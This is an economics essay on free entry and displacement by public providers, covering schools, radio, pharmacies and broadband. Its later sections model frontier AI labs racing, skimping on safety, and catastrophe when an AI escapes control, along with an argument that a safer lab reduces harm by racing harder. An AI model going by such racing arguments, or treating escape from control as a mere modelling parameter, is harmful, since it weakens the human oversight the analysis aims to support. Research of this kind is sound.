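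This market can settle in two states. If each private firm expects the others to stay out, it stays out too, because a lone entrant would lose 84. The public firm then supplies everyone at a price of 12. If private firms expect seven to enter, seven do enter, the government sells the whole public firm, and each entrant makes a small profit at a price of about 20.2.

Four private firms would also break even, but this equilibrium is unstable. A fifth firm would earn 44 and make the other four profitable too, which would attract more entrants. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each lose 36 and eventually leave too.

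Haraguchi and Matsumura prove that the fully privatized outcome gives the lowest welfare of any degree of privatization the government could have committed to. In the example, welfare is 3,872 with no private firms and about 3,281 with seven, excluding the public firm's entry cost. Welfare is low because the government chooses after private firms have entered, even though it chooses the best policy it can at each stage.

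Constant marginal costs make the effect unusually strong. Haraguchi and Matsumura (2020), in *Profit-enhancing entries in mixed oligopolies*, allow marginal costs to rise with output and find that entry can still raise rivals' profits, provided the public firm's marginal cost rises slowly enough. When it rises quickly, a small cut in the public firm's output lowers its marginal cost a lot, so the government gains less from further privatization. Rivals' profits may then rise with the first few entrants and fall after that, or fall from the start.

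The effect cannot occur in the main numerical market, where every firm's marginal cost rises by 1 with each extra unit. Each new rival there lowers the others' profits from the start, so free entry leads to only one outcome. When all firms have the same costs, a second private firm can raise the first one's profit only if marginal cost rises by no more than about 0.17 per unit. Haraguchi and Matsumura point out that setting this slope to 1 for convenience, as many papers do, inadvertently rules out the effect.

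In one of their examples with rising costs, the outcome depends on the entry cost. No private firm enters when it is 170, some always enter when it is 60, and at 100 there are three equilibria, one of them without any private firms. They conclude that the number of private firms may be a poor guide to how competitive such a market is, since the price can be higher when there are more firms.

There is little evidence that governments respond to entry in this way. Haraguchi and Matsumura observe that the number of Japanese banks fell while the government postponed and scaled back the privatization of public banks, and that the number of electricity firms rose while it fully privatized the power company J-Power. But Lee and colleagues cite J-Power as a case where privatization came before the market opened, so entry after the opening can't have prompted it.

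In the example with constant costs, the government would do best to keep the public firm entirely in public hands, and no private firm would enter if it believed the government would do so. But an announcement alone would not convince potential entrants. If seven firms entered anyway, welfare would be 3,200 if the government kept the public firm and about 3,281 if it sold it. Potential entrants can make the same calculation, so they decide whether to enter based on how they expect the public firm to act afterwards, whatever it announces beforehand. To keep them out, the government would need to make the later sale impossible, or costly enough to outweigh the gain of about 81.

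## Evidence on whether public providers keep private firms out

Long-run neutrality predicts that private firms leave or stay out roughly in proportion to the public provider's output, and that prices return to where they were. To test this, a researcher needs to know how many private firms there would have been without the public provider.

Comparing places with and without a public provider can give the wrong answer about its effect on private firms. Between 2015 and 2018, mayors in Chile opened public pharmacies in 146 of the country's 344 counties. Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, report that these counties had about 13.6 private pharmacies per 100,000 people, while the others had 7.7. The mayors who opened public pharmacies tended to run large, well-off counties, and private pharmacies cluster in well-off areas anyway, so this difference is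 not good evidence that public pharmacies attract private ones. It is better to compare places that got a public provider at different times, for reasons unrelated to the local market.

### Private schools in the Dominican Republic

In 2012 the Dominican government ordered 28,000 new public classrooms over four years, which would have raised the total by 78 per cent. Public schools were so crowded that nearly all taught in shifts. Private schools had more than 30 per cent of pupils in the cities. These schools received no vouchers and had to cover their costs from fees, so they resemble the private firms in the theory.

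*The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets* (Dinerstein, Morales and colleagues, 2022) compares neighbourhoods that were all due to get a public school but got it in different years. The timing depended partly on chance. After a series of corruption cases, the government drew lots to decide who would build each school, and construction firms tended to finish sooner than individual engineers or architects. A neighbourhood was defined as the area within a kilometre of the school site, and the average one had three private schools with 501 pupils between them.

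| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils gained by the new public school | 402 | nearly 700 |
| Pupils lost by private schools nearby | 81 | almost 160 |
| The same loss, counted in average-sized private schools | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fall in the number of private schools | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Total enrolment in the neighbourhood did not rise, so about 320 of the new school's 402 pupils probably came from other public schools, which the programme aimed to relieve. The displacement formula therefore has to use the growth of the public sector as a whole. Using the new school's size alone would greatly exaggerate the expected closures. The average private school had 167 pupils, so the new school would have displaced 2.4 private schools if all its pupils had come from them.

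With that correction, the number of private schools changes almost as neutrality predicts. It falls more slowly than enrolment at first, perhaps because owners who have already paid for a building keep it open for a while. By the third year the neighbourhood has lost 0.78 private schools, against a predicted 0.9. The remaining schools have about 155 pupils each, close to the original 167. This match is partly automatic, because a school that closes loses all its pupils. Still, those pupils could have made other private schools larger by moving to them, but on balance they did not.

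Some of the missing schools may never have opened. By the fourth year, a private school near a new public one was over 15 percentage points more likely to have closed. In a neighbourhood with three private schools, that is about 0.45 closures, well short of the 0.78 missing schools. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different samples. Schools where pupils made below-average progress in tests were more likely to close, although some better schools closed too.

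The private schools that stayed open cut their fees by about a third, whereas neutrality implies no lasting change. Dinerstein and colleagues attribute much of the cut to families who had to find a new school. When a cheap private school closes, many of its families want another cheap one, so nearby schools have more to gain from lowering their fees.

Part of the cut in fees may be temporary. Dinerstein and colleagues estimate that private schools charge far more than it costs to teach one more pupil but earn little after paying their fixed costs, as one would expect under free entry. Such a school cannot charge a third less for long unless it cuts its costs or gains pupils. Four years after a public school opened, nearby private schools were still closing at a higher rate than elsewhere, so the market had probably not settled. But if the surviving schools have lower costs than those that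 closed, fees could stay lower permanently, as the price of bread did when some bakers had cheaper sites than others.

Displacement may also rise less steadily than the formula implies. Dinerstein and colleagues built a model of the school market and simulated programmes of different sizes. Small expansions closed few private schools, but the closure rate quickly doubled at around the size of the actual programme and kept rising for larger ones. This is probably because most schools can survive losing a few pupils, while a large loss pushes many of them below break-even at once.

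The main doubt about this study is whether the lottery fully corrects for the government's choice of where and when to build. When the lottery isn't used in the estimate, private enrolment appears to rise after a public school opens if the neighbourhoods are drawn large, and to fall if they are drawn small, perhaps because the government looked for cheap land in the emptier parts of growing districts. With the lottery, private enrolment falls in both cases. But private schools had begun to close slightly before the public school opened. Dinerstein and colleagues think owners could see the building going up and left early. Some neighbourhoods also got a second public school, which would add to the effect in later years.

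The study was heavily revised between 2019 and 2022, but both versions find that many private schools closed and that the survivors lowered their fees. *The Competitive Effects of Improved Public Provision* (Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero, 2019) reported that new public schools raised test scores, while the 2022 version finds no effect.

### Markets too small for a private firm

A public provider can displace a private firm only where one would otherwise operate. In the numerical market, suppose the most anyone would pay for a loaf were 25 instead of 100. A lone private bakery would earn about 104 before its entry cost of 150, so none would open. A public bakery that priced at marginal cost would therefore displace no private firm. It would lose about 72, but buyers would gain about 78, so welfare would rise by about 6. This bakery would wrongly fail the no-loss test, because the test is based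 on the assumption that private firms would supply the bread if the public firm did not.

American public radio stations receive funding mainly for news, classical music and jazz, formats that some commercial stations also broadcast. In *Public Radio in the United States*, Berry and Waldfogel (1997) examined whether public stations took listeners and revenue from commercial stations, and whether they kept commercial stations off the air. They found that public stations displaced commercial ones in large markets, mainly in classical music and to a lesser extent in jazz.

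The study sorted 165 markets into five groups by population, from those with fewer than 245,500 people to those with more than about 1.2 million, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest, *Does Public Radio Compete with Commercial Radio?* (1998). Public stations risked duplicating a commercial service only in the larger markets. Small cities had much less variety in commercial radio, so a public classical station there usually added something that no commercial station would have provided.

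Most of the subsidy went to stations with no commercial competitor in their format, and Berry and Waldfogel estimate that roughly a quarter supported direct competition with existing commercial stations. According to the digest, a third of the public funding for jazz and classical stations went to markets where commercial stations would have offered similar programmes if public radio had not existed. This second figure is closer to displacement as defined in the theory because it includes commercial stations that never opened.

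Berry and Waldfogel studied public stations that were not assigned to cities by lottery, so a comparison across cities could understate or overstate displacement. A city with many classical music lovers is likely to attract both public and commercial classical stations, which would hide some displacement. If public broadcasters instead chose cities that commercial stations had passed over, the comparison would exaggerate displacement. Berry and Waldfogel also stress that whether displacement makes the funding wasteful depends on how similar the programmes are and how much listeners value them.

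Later figures show that the number of commercial classical stations fell roughly in line with their audience. The National Endowment for the Arts counted 40 of these stations in 1998 and 28 in 2005, a fall of 30 per cent. The number of people listening to them at a given time fell by 26 per cent, to 246,100, so the average audience per station hardly changed, rising from about 8,300 to 8,800. The figures do not show why the audience shrank, but free entry implies this pattern whatever the cause, because a station still needs about the same audience to cover its costs.

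Market choice also matters in American telecommunications, where some cities run their own networks. Hauge, Jamison and Gentry (2008), in *Bureaucrats as entrepreneurs*, compared the markets that these cities served with the markets that private companies entered to compete with the established local telephone firm. The private entrants chose markets where they expected to make a profit, while cities seemed to respond to politics or to a wish to give the established firm a competitor. As a result, cities tended to serve markets that private entrants did not.

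Hauge and colleagues also found that a city network did not affect the probability that a private entrant would serve the same market. This appears to show no displacement, whereas neutrality predicts some. But if cities mostly build where private firms have little interest, there are few private firms to displace. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a city built a network in a market that several private firms were about to enter.

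### A public rival that sells something different

Public radio displaced commercial classical stations but not commercial news stations, and market size cannot explain the difference. The NBER digest reports that public and commercial news programmes did not seem to be substitutes, so a public news station can be large without taking much of the audience that a commercial one needs.

Public pharmacies in Chile are a stronger test because they sell the same drugs as private ones, at about a third of the price. Yet by the end of 2018 they had only about 4 per cent of the market. Each county had only one public pharmacy, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. Public pharmacies also had shorter opening hours, longer waits and far fewer versions of each drug.

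Atal and colleagues used the public pharmacies' different opening dates to estimate the effect on private pharmacies. After eighteen months, private sales had fallen by about 4 per cent. That is close to the public pharmacies' market share, which suggests that they took customers from private pharmacies and added few new ones. Atal and colleagues could not measure total sales directly, but they found no sign that people's health had improved, as it might have if many more people had been taking their medicine.

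Counties with a public pharmacy had about 13 private ones on average. Given the fall in sales, neutrality predicts that roughly half a private pharmacy per county would eventually close, on average. Atal and colleagues do not test this directly because they study sales and prices, not openings and closures. Such a small change would be hard to detect within eighteen months, even by counting pharmacies.

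The type of pharmacy at risk may matter more than the number at risk. Three chains had about 80 per cent of the market. A chain can absorb a 4 per cent loss of sales without closing a shop, but an independent pharmacy may not be able to, because it has less bargaining power with suppliers. Critics of the policy made this point at the time, adding that the independents had taken no part in the price-fixing scandal that made public pharmacies popular.

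Prices at private pharmacies rose by 1 per cent, although neutrality predicts no change. Atal and colleagues attribute the increase to the most price-sensitive customers moving to the public pharmacy, which left private pharmacies with less price-sensitive customers. Neutrality for differentiated products assumes instead that a new product takes the same fraction of customers from every rival.

The higher price also makes closures less likely, because it helps pharmacies cover their fixed costs despite losing sales. Private pharmacies had an average profit margin of about 40 per cent. If that is the margin on each sale, a price rise of 1 per cent increases the profit per sale by 2.5 per cent. With 4 per cent fewer sales, total profit before fixed costs then falls by about 1.6 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

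Where private pharmacies were close to the public one, their sales fell by 4.4 per cent and their prices rose by 0.7 per cent. Where they were farther away, sales fell by 3.2 per cent and prices rose by 1.3 per cent. A better public pharmacy with more branches would probably have displaced more private sales and might have held prices down. Atal and colleagues note that private prices fell when the Mexican government opened milk shops and when more shops joined a subsidized programme in the Dominican Republic.

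The study's main weakness is that mayors chose when to open the public pharmacies, and many opened them just before the 2016 local elections. Atal and colleagues find little connection between the opening date and the state of the local drug market, and sales and prices showed no unusual trend before the openings. Slow health permits caused some of the delays, and these are unlikely to have affected private pharmacies. A larger concern for the theory is that the effects on sales and prices were still growing after eighteen months, so they do not show where the market will settle.

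### Where few firms can enter

An internet provider has to lay cable past thousands of homes before it can sell to any of them. Few firms can do this in the same city, so a city-owned network may reduce their profits without driving any of them out. The public bakery had the same effect when only four private firms knew how to bake.

*Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?* (Wilson, 2025) estimates how much American households value different internet services and combines these estimates with a model of how private and city-owned providers decide to enter and invest. It then simulates a ban on city-owned networks. North Carolina restricts such networks, and Pomona College's *Q&A* with Wilson describes a city there that had to stop serving neighbouring towns after a court upheld the restrictions.

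In the model, the possibility of a city network deters some private firms from laying fibre-optic cable, because they would have to share the market with the city. It leads others to lay cable sooner in the hope that the city will then decide not to build, which economists call preemption. Counting private firms only in cities that already have a public network would not capture preemption, because it happens where the city has not built. Wilson finds that the deterrent effect is larger, so city networks reduce private investment in fibre overall.

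The simulated ban on city networks lowers consumer surplus and the cities' profits by a combined $27 billion over ten years and raises private firms' profits by $23 billion. Under long-run neutrality, the ban would affect neither buyers nor private firms. Private firms instead gain almost as much as consumers and cities lose, so city networks in the model mostly reduce the profits of firms that face few rivals.

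These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how firms plan ahead, since no nationwide ban has taken place. Zou (2025) uses a different model of the same industry, in which providers decide place by place where to expand. Preliminary results in an August draft suggested that city networks would extend access to fibre by 9 per cent but lower total welfare, because private firms would respond by disinvesting. Private firms also pull back in Wilson's model, but there city networks raise total welfare by about $4 billion.

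### Public networks that attract private firms

A public network can also make entry cheaper, as the public bakery did by training apprentices, in which case neutrality no longer holds. If a city lays cable and leases capacity on it, private providers can reach customers without digging up the streets.

Ford's *Empirical Study* used Florida data to test whether public investment in communications keeps private firms out or attracts them by creating wholesale markets and economic growth. It found strong evidence that public investment attracts them. A later report argues the opposite. It calls a subsidized city network a "poison pill" for private investment and argues that such a network may drive out unsubsidized competitors, according to a summary on the Benton Institute's page *The Impact of Government-Owned Broadband Networks on Private Investment and Consumer Welfare*.

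Community Networks, a website that supports city-owned networks, notes that Ford wrote both, and dismisses the later report as the work of a think tank funded by telecommunications companies. Regardless of who funded it, the passage that Benton summarizes is based on the economics of subsidies, while the Florida study examines what private firms did.

City growth may explain the Florida result, because a growing city attracts private providers and can also better afford a public network. The two could then appear together even if neither causes the other. Comparing cities that lease capacity to private firms with cities that only sell to households would help test this. If public networks attract entrants by lowering their costs, the effect should appear mainly in the cities that lease.

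## Research races with free entry and shared risk

The bakeries, schools and internet providers discussed so far compete to sell something. AI labs do too, but they also compete for a prize, the commercial lead that may go to whichever lab first reaches some level of capability. Long-run neutrality also holds in such races. This matters if the technology is dangerous, because a lab that slows down may only make room for another.

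### A contest for a prize

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and it costs a lab 4 to enter the race. Each lab then decides how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort. This is known as a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying. If a lab spends *x* and the total is *X*, its expected profit is

100*x*/*X* − *x* − 4.

With five labs, each does best by spending 16 on effort, for a total of 80. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 20, and pays 16 for effort and 4 to enter, so it breaks even. With a sixth lab in the race, each would lose about 1.2, so the sixth stays out.

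Together, the five labs spend 100 to win a prize worth 100. If the prize were worth the same to society no matter who won it or when, a single lab making almost no effort could deliver it for little more than 4. Entry would then be pure business stealing, because an entrant's whole chance of winning would come at the expense of the other labs' chances. In practice, research effort also brings the discovery forward, so not all of the spending is wasted.

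If one lab cuts its effort from 16 to 8 and the other four stay in the race, each of the four raises its effort to about 17.4, because a unit of effort is now a larger share of the total. Total effort therefore falls from 80 to about 77.6, rather than to the 72 it would reach if the four did not respond. The four labs earn about 1 each.

Under free entry, that profit attracts newcomers. The most a lab can earn before its entry cost is 100(1 − *X*/100)², which depends only on total effort, *X*, and equals the entry cost of 4 only when *X* is 80. The four rivals go back to spending 16 each, and newcomers supply the missing 8. The lab that held back now has a 10 per cent chance of winning and loses 2, and the race is as intense as before.

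The missing 8 units are half a lab's effort. If the number of labs must be whole, a newcomer would raise the total to about 82 and lose about 0.7, so it would stay out and the total would remain at 77.6. But if two labs each cut their effort to 8, one newcomer with an effort of 16 exactly replaces the lost effort.

### Cooperation between some of the labs

Anderson and colleagues apply neutrality to a standard model of a patent race. Each firm pays to enter and then pays a running cost until one of them makes the discovery. A firm that spends more is more likely to succeed in any given month. Its expected profit depends on its own rate of discovery and on the sum of all the firms' rates, so free entry fixes that sum just as it fixes total output in the bread market.

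Suppose some of the firms agree to maximize their joint profit. They spend less on research, because none gains by winning at a partner's expense. More firms then enter, and the total rate of innovation returns to where it was. For example, if five firms each have a 0.1 chance a year of making the discovery, the average wait is about two years. If two of them agree to slow down, new entrants make up the difference and the average wait stays the same. Anderson and colleagues conclude that any benefit of research cooperation to society must come from something other than its effect on total innovation.

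This result holds only if at least one firm outside the agreement joins the race. Erkal (2007), in *Cooperative R&D under Uncertainty with Free Entry*, finds that the total rate is then unaffected, but that it rises without outsiders. The effect of an agreement therefore depends on whether it covers every potential competitor or only the current leaders.

Erkal also finds that cooperation is profitable under free entry only if the partners share their results. In the contest above, two labs that maximize their joint profit behave like one competitor. Total effort falls to 75 until a new lab enters and brings it back to 80. The pair then spends 16 instead of 32 and has a one in five chance of winning, but it has paid two entry costs and loses 4. Labs that cooperate only to slow the race would need some other benefit from the agreement or have to accept the loss.

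### When each firm does harm

In the numerical bread market so far, the public firm has done best by producing until its marginal cost equals the price. We can extend this rule to a market where every private firm harms third parties. We derived the next two results ourselves from the displacement formula, not from a published paper.

Suppose each private firm does harm *h* simply by operating, and the public firm does none. The number of private firms is (*Q* − *q*₀)/*q*, so welfare is

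*W* = *CS* + *pq*₀ − *c*₀(*q*₀) − *K*₀ − *h*(*Q* − *q*₀)/*q*.

Free entry still fixes the price *p*, total output *Q* and each rival's output *q*. One more unit from the public firm replaces 1/*q* of a rival and so prevents harm of *h*/*q*. The public firm should therefore expand until

*c*₀′(*q*₀) = *p* + *h*/*q*.

If *h* is 50, each unit the public firm makes prevents 5 of harm, because a rival makes 10 units. The public firm should therefore produce 25 units instead of 20. Its profit falls from 50 to 37.5, but the extra 5 units displace another half of a rival and prevent 25 of harm, so welfare rises by 12.5.

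The no-loss test changes too. At 25 units, the public firm displaces 2.5 rivals that would have done 125 of harm, so it would be worth having even if it lost up to 125. If the government could charge each private firm a fee of 50, equal to the harm that firm does, welfare would be about 3,074 instead of 2,963. The price would rise to about 23.1, and marginal-cost pricing would again be the right rule for the public firm.

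A firm that is safer than its rivals usually still does some harm. Let *h*₀ be the harm it does and *d* the number of rivals it displaces. Its entry lowers total harm if and only if

*h*₀ < *d* × *h*.

A firm that is safer than a typical rival can therefore still raise total harm when it enters. If it does 60 per cent as much harm as a rival, it must displace at least 0.6 of a rival to keep total harm from rising. In the numerical market, a safer firm that makes 20 units displaces two rivals. If the safer firm causes 30 units of harm and each rival causes 50, total harm falls from 400 to 330. But if only four private firms know how to bake, and all four stay when the safer firm opens, total harm rises from 200 to 230.

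This condition treats the harm from an operating rival as fixed, whatever its output. If harm depends on output, a safer firm can also reduce harm by leading its rivals to produce less. With four private bakers, a public firm that makes 25 units reduces their combined output from about 66.7 units to 50. The public firm lowers total harm if each of its units does less than two thirds as much harm as one of theirs.

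### A safer lab in the race

The same reasoning gives an uncomfortable result for research races. Suppose each unit of effort in the contest does 1 unit of harm, except at one lab, where it does 0.8. The next table, also our own calculation, shows total harm for three levels of effort by the safer lab. The safer lab has four rivals throughout the middle column, while in the last column the number of rivals adjusts until they break even.

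| Effort of the safer lab | Total harm with four rivals | Total harm under free entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.0 | 78.4 (4.5 rivals) |
| 16 | 76.8 | 76.8 (4 rivals) |
| 32 | 78.1 | 73.6 (3 rivals) |

When the number of rivals is fixed at four, the safer lab reduces harm by holding back. Under free entry, holding back increases harm because newcomers replace the lab's effort with more dangerous effort of their own. In that case, the lab would reduce harm by racing harder and pushing a rival out.

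A lab that wants to race could find this argument convenient, so the argument's conditions matter. The lab's work must be safer than its rivals' per unit of effort; better intentions are not enough. Rivals must also leave or stay out when the lab expands. If the lab doubles its effort to 32 and no rival leaves, total harm rises by about 1.3. Each of the four rivals would then lose about 1.6, but a lab with a patient owner may operate at a loss for years.

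### How risk rises with the number of labs

Formal work on the danger of AI races began with *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams to the model can increase the danger of a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model as follows. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is for a team when another team wins, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

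When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. If *μ* is no larger than *e*, the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

With both set to 1, the danger is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 with three and 80 with four. These numbers only illustrate the formula, but in them each extra team adds less to the danger than the one before.

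In this model too, a completely safe team's effect on risk depends on whether it displaces a racing team. With *μ* at 1, a team that insisted on complete safety could never win, because its score could not exceed zero. The risk would stay at 75 per cent if it joined three racing teams, but would fall to 67 per cent if it replaced one of them, because only two would then be racing.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. They find that entry that only splits the industry's existing resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. They also find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to a summary by their university, UChicago Harris (2026), this is partly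 because such an entrant would encourage private competitors to be more careful.

### Gan's estimates for two, three and four labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the danger. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that advances more slowly knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability.

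A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of fixed value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
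|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three labs are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that three labs choose to spend half of their computing power on research. The other rows follow from these choices. If the starting assumption is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with still lower median estimates, of 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

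The model is more useful for explaining why extra labs speed up the race. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the period, for a lab to accept the delay. The required reduction is 0.25 per cent under a common rule, 5.0 per cent with two labs racing, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. In the three-lab case, discounting of future profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only its own third of the harm that its speed does to the industry. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a lab that arrives earlier reduces the others' chances of winning. Gan calls this business stealing, the same force that makes free entry excessive in the bread market.

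Gan divides the industry's hazard by the number of labs, so four labs moving at a given speed are together no more dangerous than three. The whole increase from 75 to 81 per cent therefore comes from labs moving faster. This assumption may understate the danger of an additional lab.

Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own. An extra lab then adds danger directly. But entry no longer reduces the share of its own hazard that each lab takes into account, and the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs stand to gain, so each lab may slow down a little when a fourth joins. Total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five in the cases Gan calculates. If three labs kept to the same speed when a fourth joined, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 84 per cent.

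The better assumption depends on the source of the danger. If a catastrophe can start at any lab whose AI escapes control, a fixed hazard per lab seems more natural. If only the most capable system is dangerous, an extra lab behind the leader adds risk only if it makes the leader hurry.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then lets one of the three labs cut its research alone, to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would set. The other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves by binding all three labs.

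Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself. If the other two had kept racing at 50 per cent, the probability would have fallen to about 61 per cent, because the one lab's restraint removes nearly a third of the hazard. The other labs' response lowers it by only about 4 more points.

Predictions of how other labs respond when one slows down differ between models. In the simple contest, the others speed up. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the others should slow down too if the first lab's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down after a small cut only if the prize is large enough compared with the business that each lab keeps anyway. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and with four labs more than eight times.

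Gan takes the number of labs as given, so nobody can enter when one of the three slows down. We can estimate the effect of free entry by adding a newcomer with the same computing power and hazard as the others, keeping each lab's hazard fixed. The restrained lab now arrives about 51 months after its rivals and has about 2 per cent of a racing lab's weight in the contest. The newcomer would therefore face almost the same competition as the third lab did in the original race, and its expected payoff would be only about 2 per cent lower than that lab's was. It would probably enter unless the third lab had been barely covering its costs.

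Three labs would then be racing at 50 per cent again, with a slow fourth lab behind them, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 75.5 per cent. Free entry would reduce the benefit of the restraint from 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve to zero, or very slightly below. If a newcomer had only an even chance of entering, the figure would be about 13 per cent.

A common rule has the same weakness if it does not bind newcomers. If the three existing labs slowed down and three new ones took their places in the race, the risk would be about 76 per cent. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that newcomers can match the leaders' computing power and start at the same time. How realistic this assumption is depends on how easily new developers can enter frontier AI.

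The next table uses Gan's numbers to compare two cases, one in which a safety-motivated lab replaces one of three racing labs and one in which it joins them as a fourth. Each lab again carries its own hazard. The top left cell is Gan's own result. In the remaining cells, we assume that the other labs keep their original speed.

| The new lab | Takes a rival's place | Becomes a fourth lab |
|---|---|---|
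| Moves at the pace of a common rule | 57% | 75.5% |
| Races, with half of a rival's hazard | 69% | 80% |
| Races, and is as dangerous as its rivals | 75% | 84% |

A lab that races with half of a rival's hazard reduces the risk by about 6 points if it displaces a rival and adds about 5 points if it does not. It leaves the risk unchanged if it displaces exactly half a rival, as the condition derived above implies. A lab that stays out of the race does little harm in either case, but it reduces the risk only by keeping a racing lab out, which it is unlikely to do if it leaves its place in the contest open.

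### Whether the danger itself deters entry

The risk of catastrophe may not keep firms out of a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of firms, firms race even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explains in the university's summary that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-player race. Both players bear the catastrophe, so the harm, however large, cancels out when each compares moving now with waiting.

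Suppose a catastrophe would cost a lab's owners 1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening whether or not they enter. They expect to lose 100 either way, so that loss doesn't affect their decision. Only the risk they would add matters. If their entry raised the probability by 1 percentage point, they would expect to lose another 10, which is more than they could expect to earn in a contest where labs just break even. But if they believed that another lab would enter if they didn't, they would think their entry added no risk.

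A catastrophe also destroys the prize, and this risk does discourage entry. If there is an even chance that nobody survives to collect a prize of 100, its expected value is 50. In the simple contest, free entry then leads to about 3.5 labs and a total effort of about 36, instead of five labs and a total effort of 80.

Making the race safer therefore also makes it more attractive. If better safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent, the expected prize would rise to 60 and total effort would rise by about a quarter. Gan finds a similar effect even when no new labs enter. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the three labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

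The same happens when every lab has to spend more on safety. If safety's share of computing power rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs take the extra computing power from their customers and increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, so the safety work is well worth doing. Even without displacing any lab, a safety-motivated lab that shares its methods may have a similar effect if other labs use them.

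### Restraint between rivals who can watch each other

In all these models, labs choose their speed once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead adjust their speed continuously as they watch each other. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

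If the risk is low, both firms race forever. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can stop when they get too far ahead of safety and wait for it to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. The danger restrains these firms, unlike the shared catastrophe in the two-player race above, because each can reduce the risk to its own profits by pausing when it leads.

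This model also has a fixed number of firms, and free entry would probably make restraint harder. Firms hold back to protect future profits, and entrants reduce those profits. In the slower equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind always races until it catches up, so a pause by the leaders gives a newcomer time to reach them. Only the most capable system is dangerous in this model, so the newcomer adds no risk until it passes the leaders. Once it has caught up, it may have as much reason to pause as they do.

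Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Existing labs can try to monitor each other's progress, but they may not know about a new competitor until it releases something.

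## How open frontier AI is to new developers

New developers can replace a lab that slows down only if they exist and can afford to enter the market. The free-entry models assume that there are always potential entrants able to pay the entry cost, that firms enter until the last one just breaks even, and that all firms have about the same costs. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

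### Who wants to enter

Frontier AI attracts many founders and investors. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 "neolabs", research startups that usually come out of leading AI companies or universities, and puts their total funding at $40 billion. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised a combined $5.3 billion when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Radical Ventures owns stakes in several neolabs, so it has an interest in making the field look open, but the sums are large even if it has overcounted the labs.

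Six of these labs have raised $1 billion or more and appear in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts that FutureSearch published in August 2026 and has since updated.

| Lab | Founded | Best-known founder | Money raised | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, ex-OpenAI | about $8 billion | none |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, ex-OpenAI | over $2 billion | Inkling series, from July 2026 |
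| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin, ex-DeepMind | $2.1 to $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, October 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | late 2025 | David Silver, ex-DeepMind | $1.1 billion | none |
| AMI Labs | late 2025 | Yann LeCun, ex-Meta | $1.0 billion | none |
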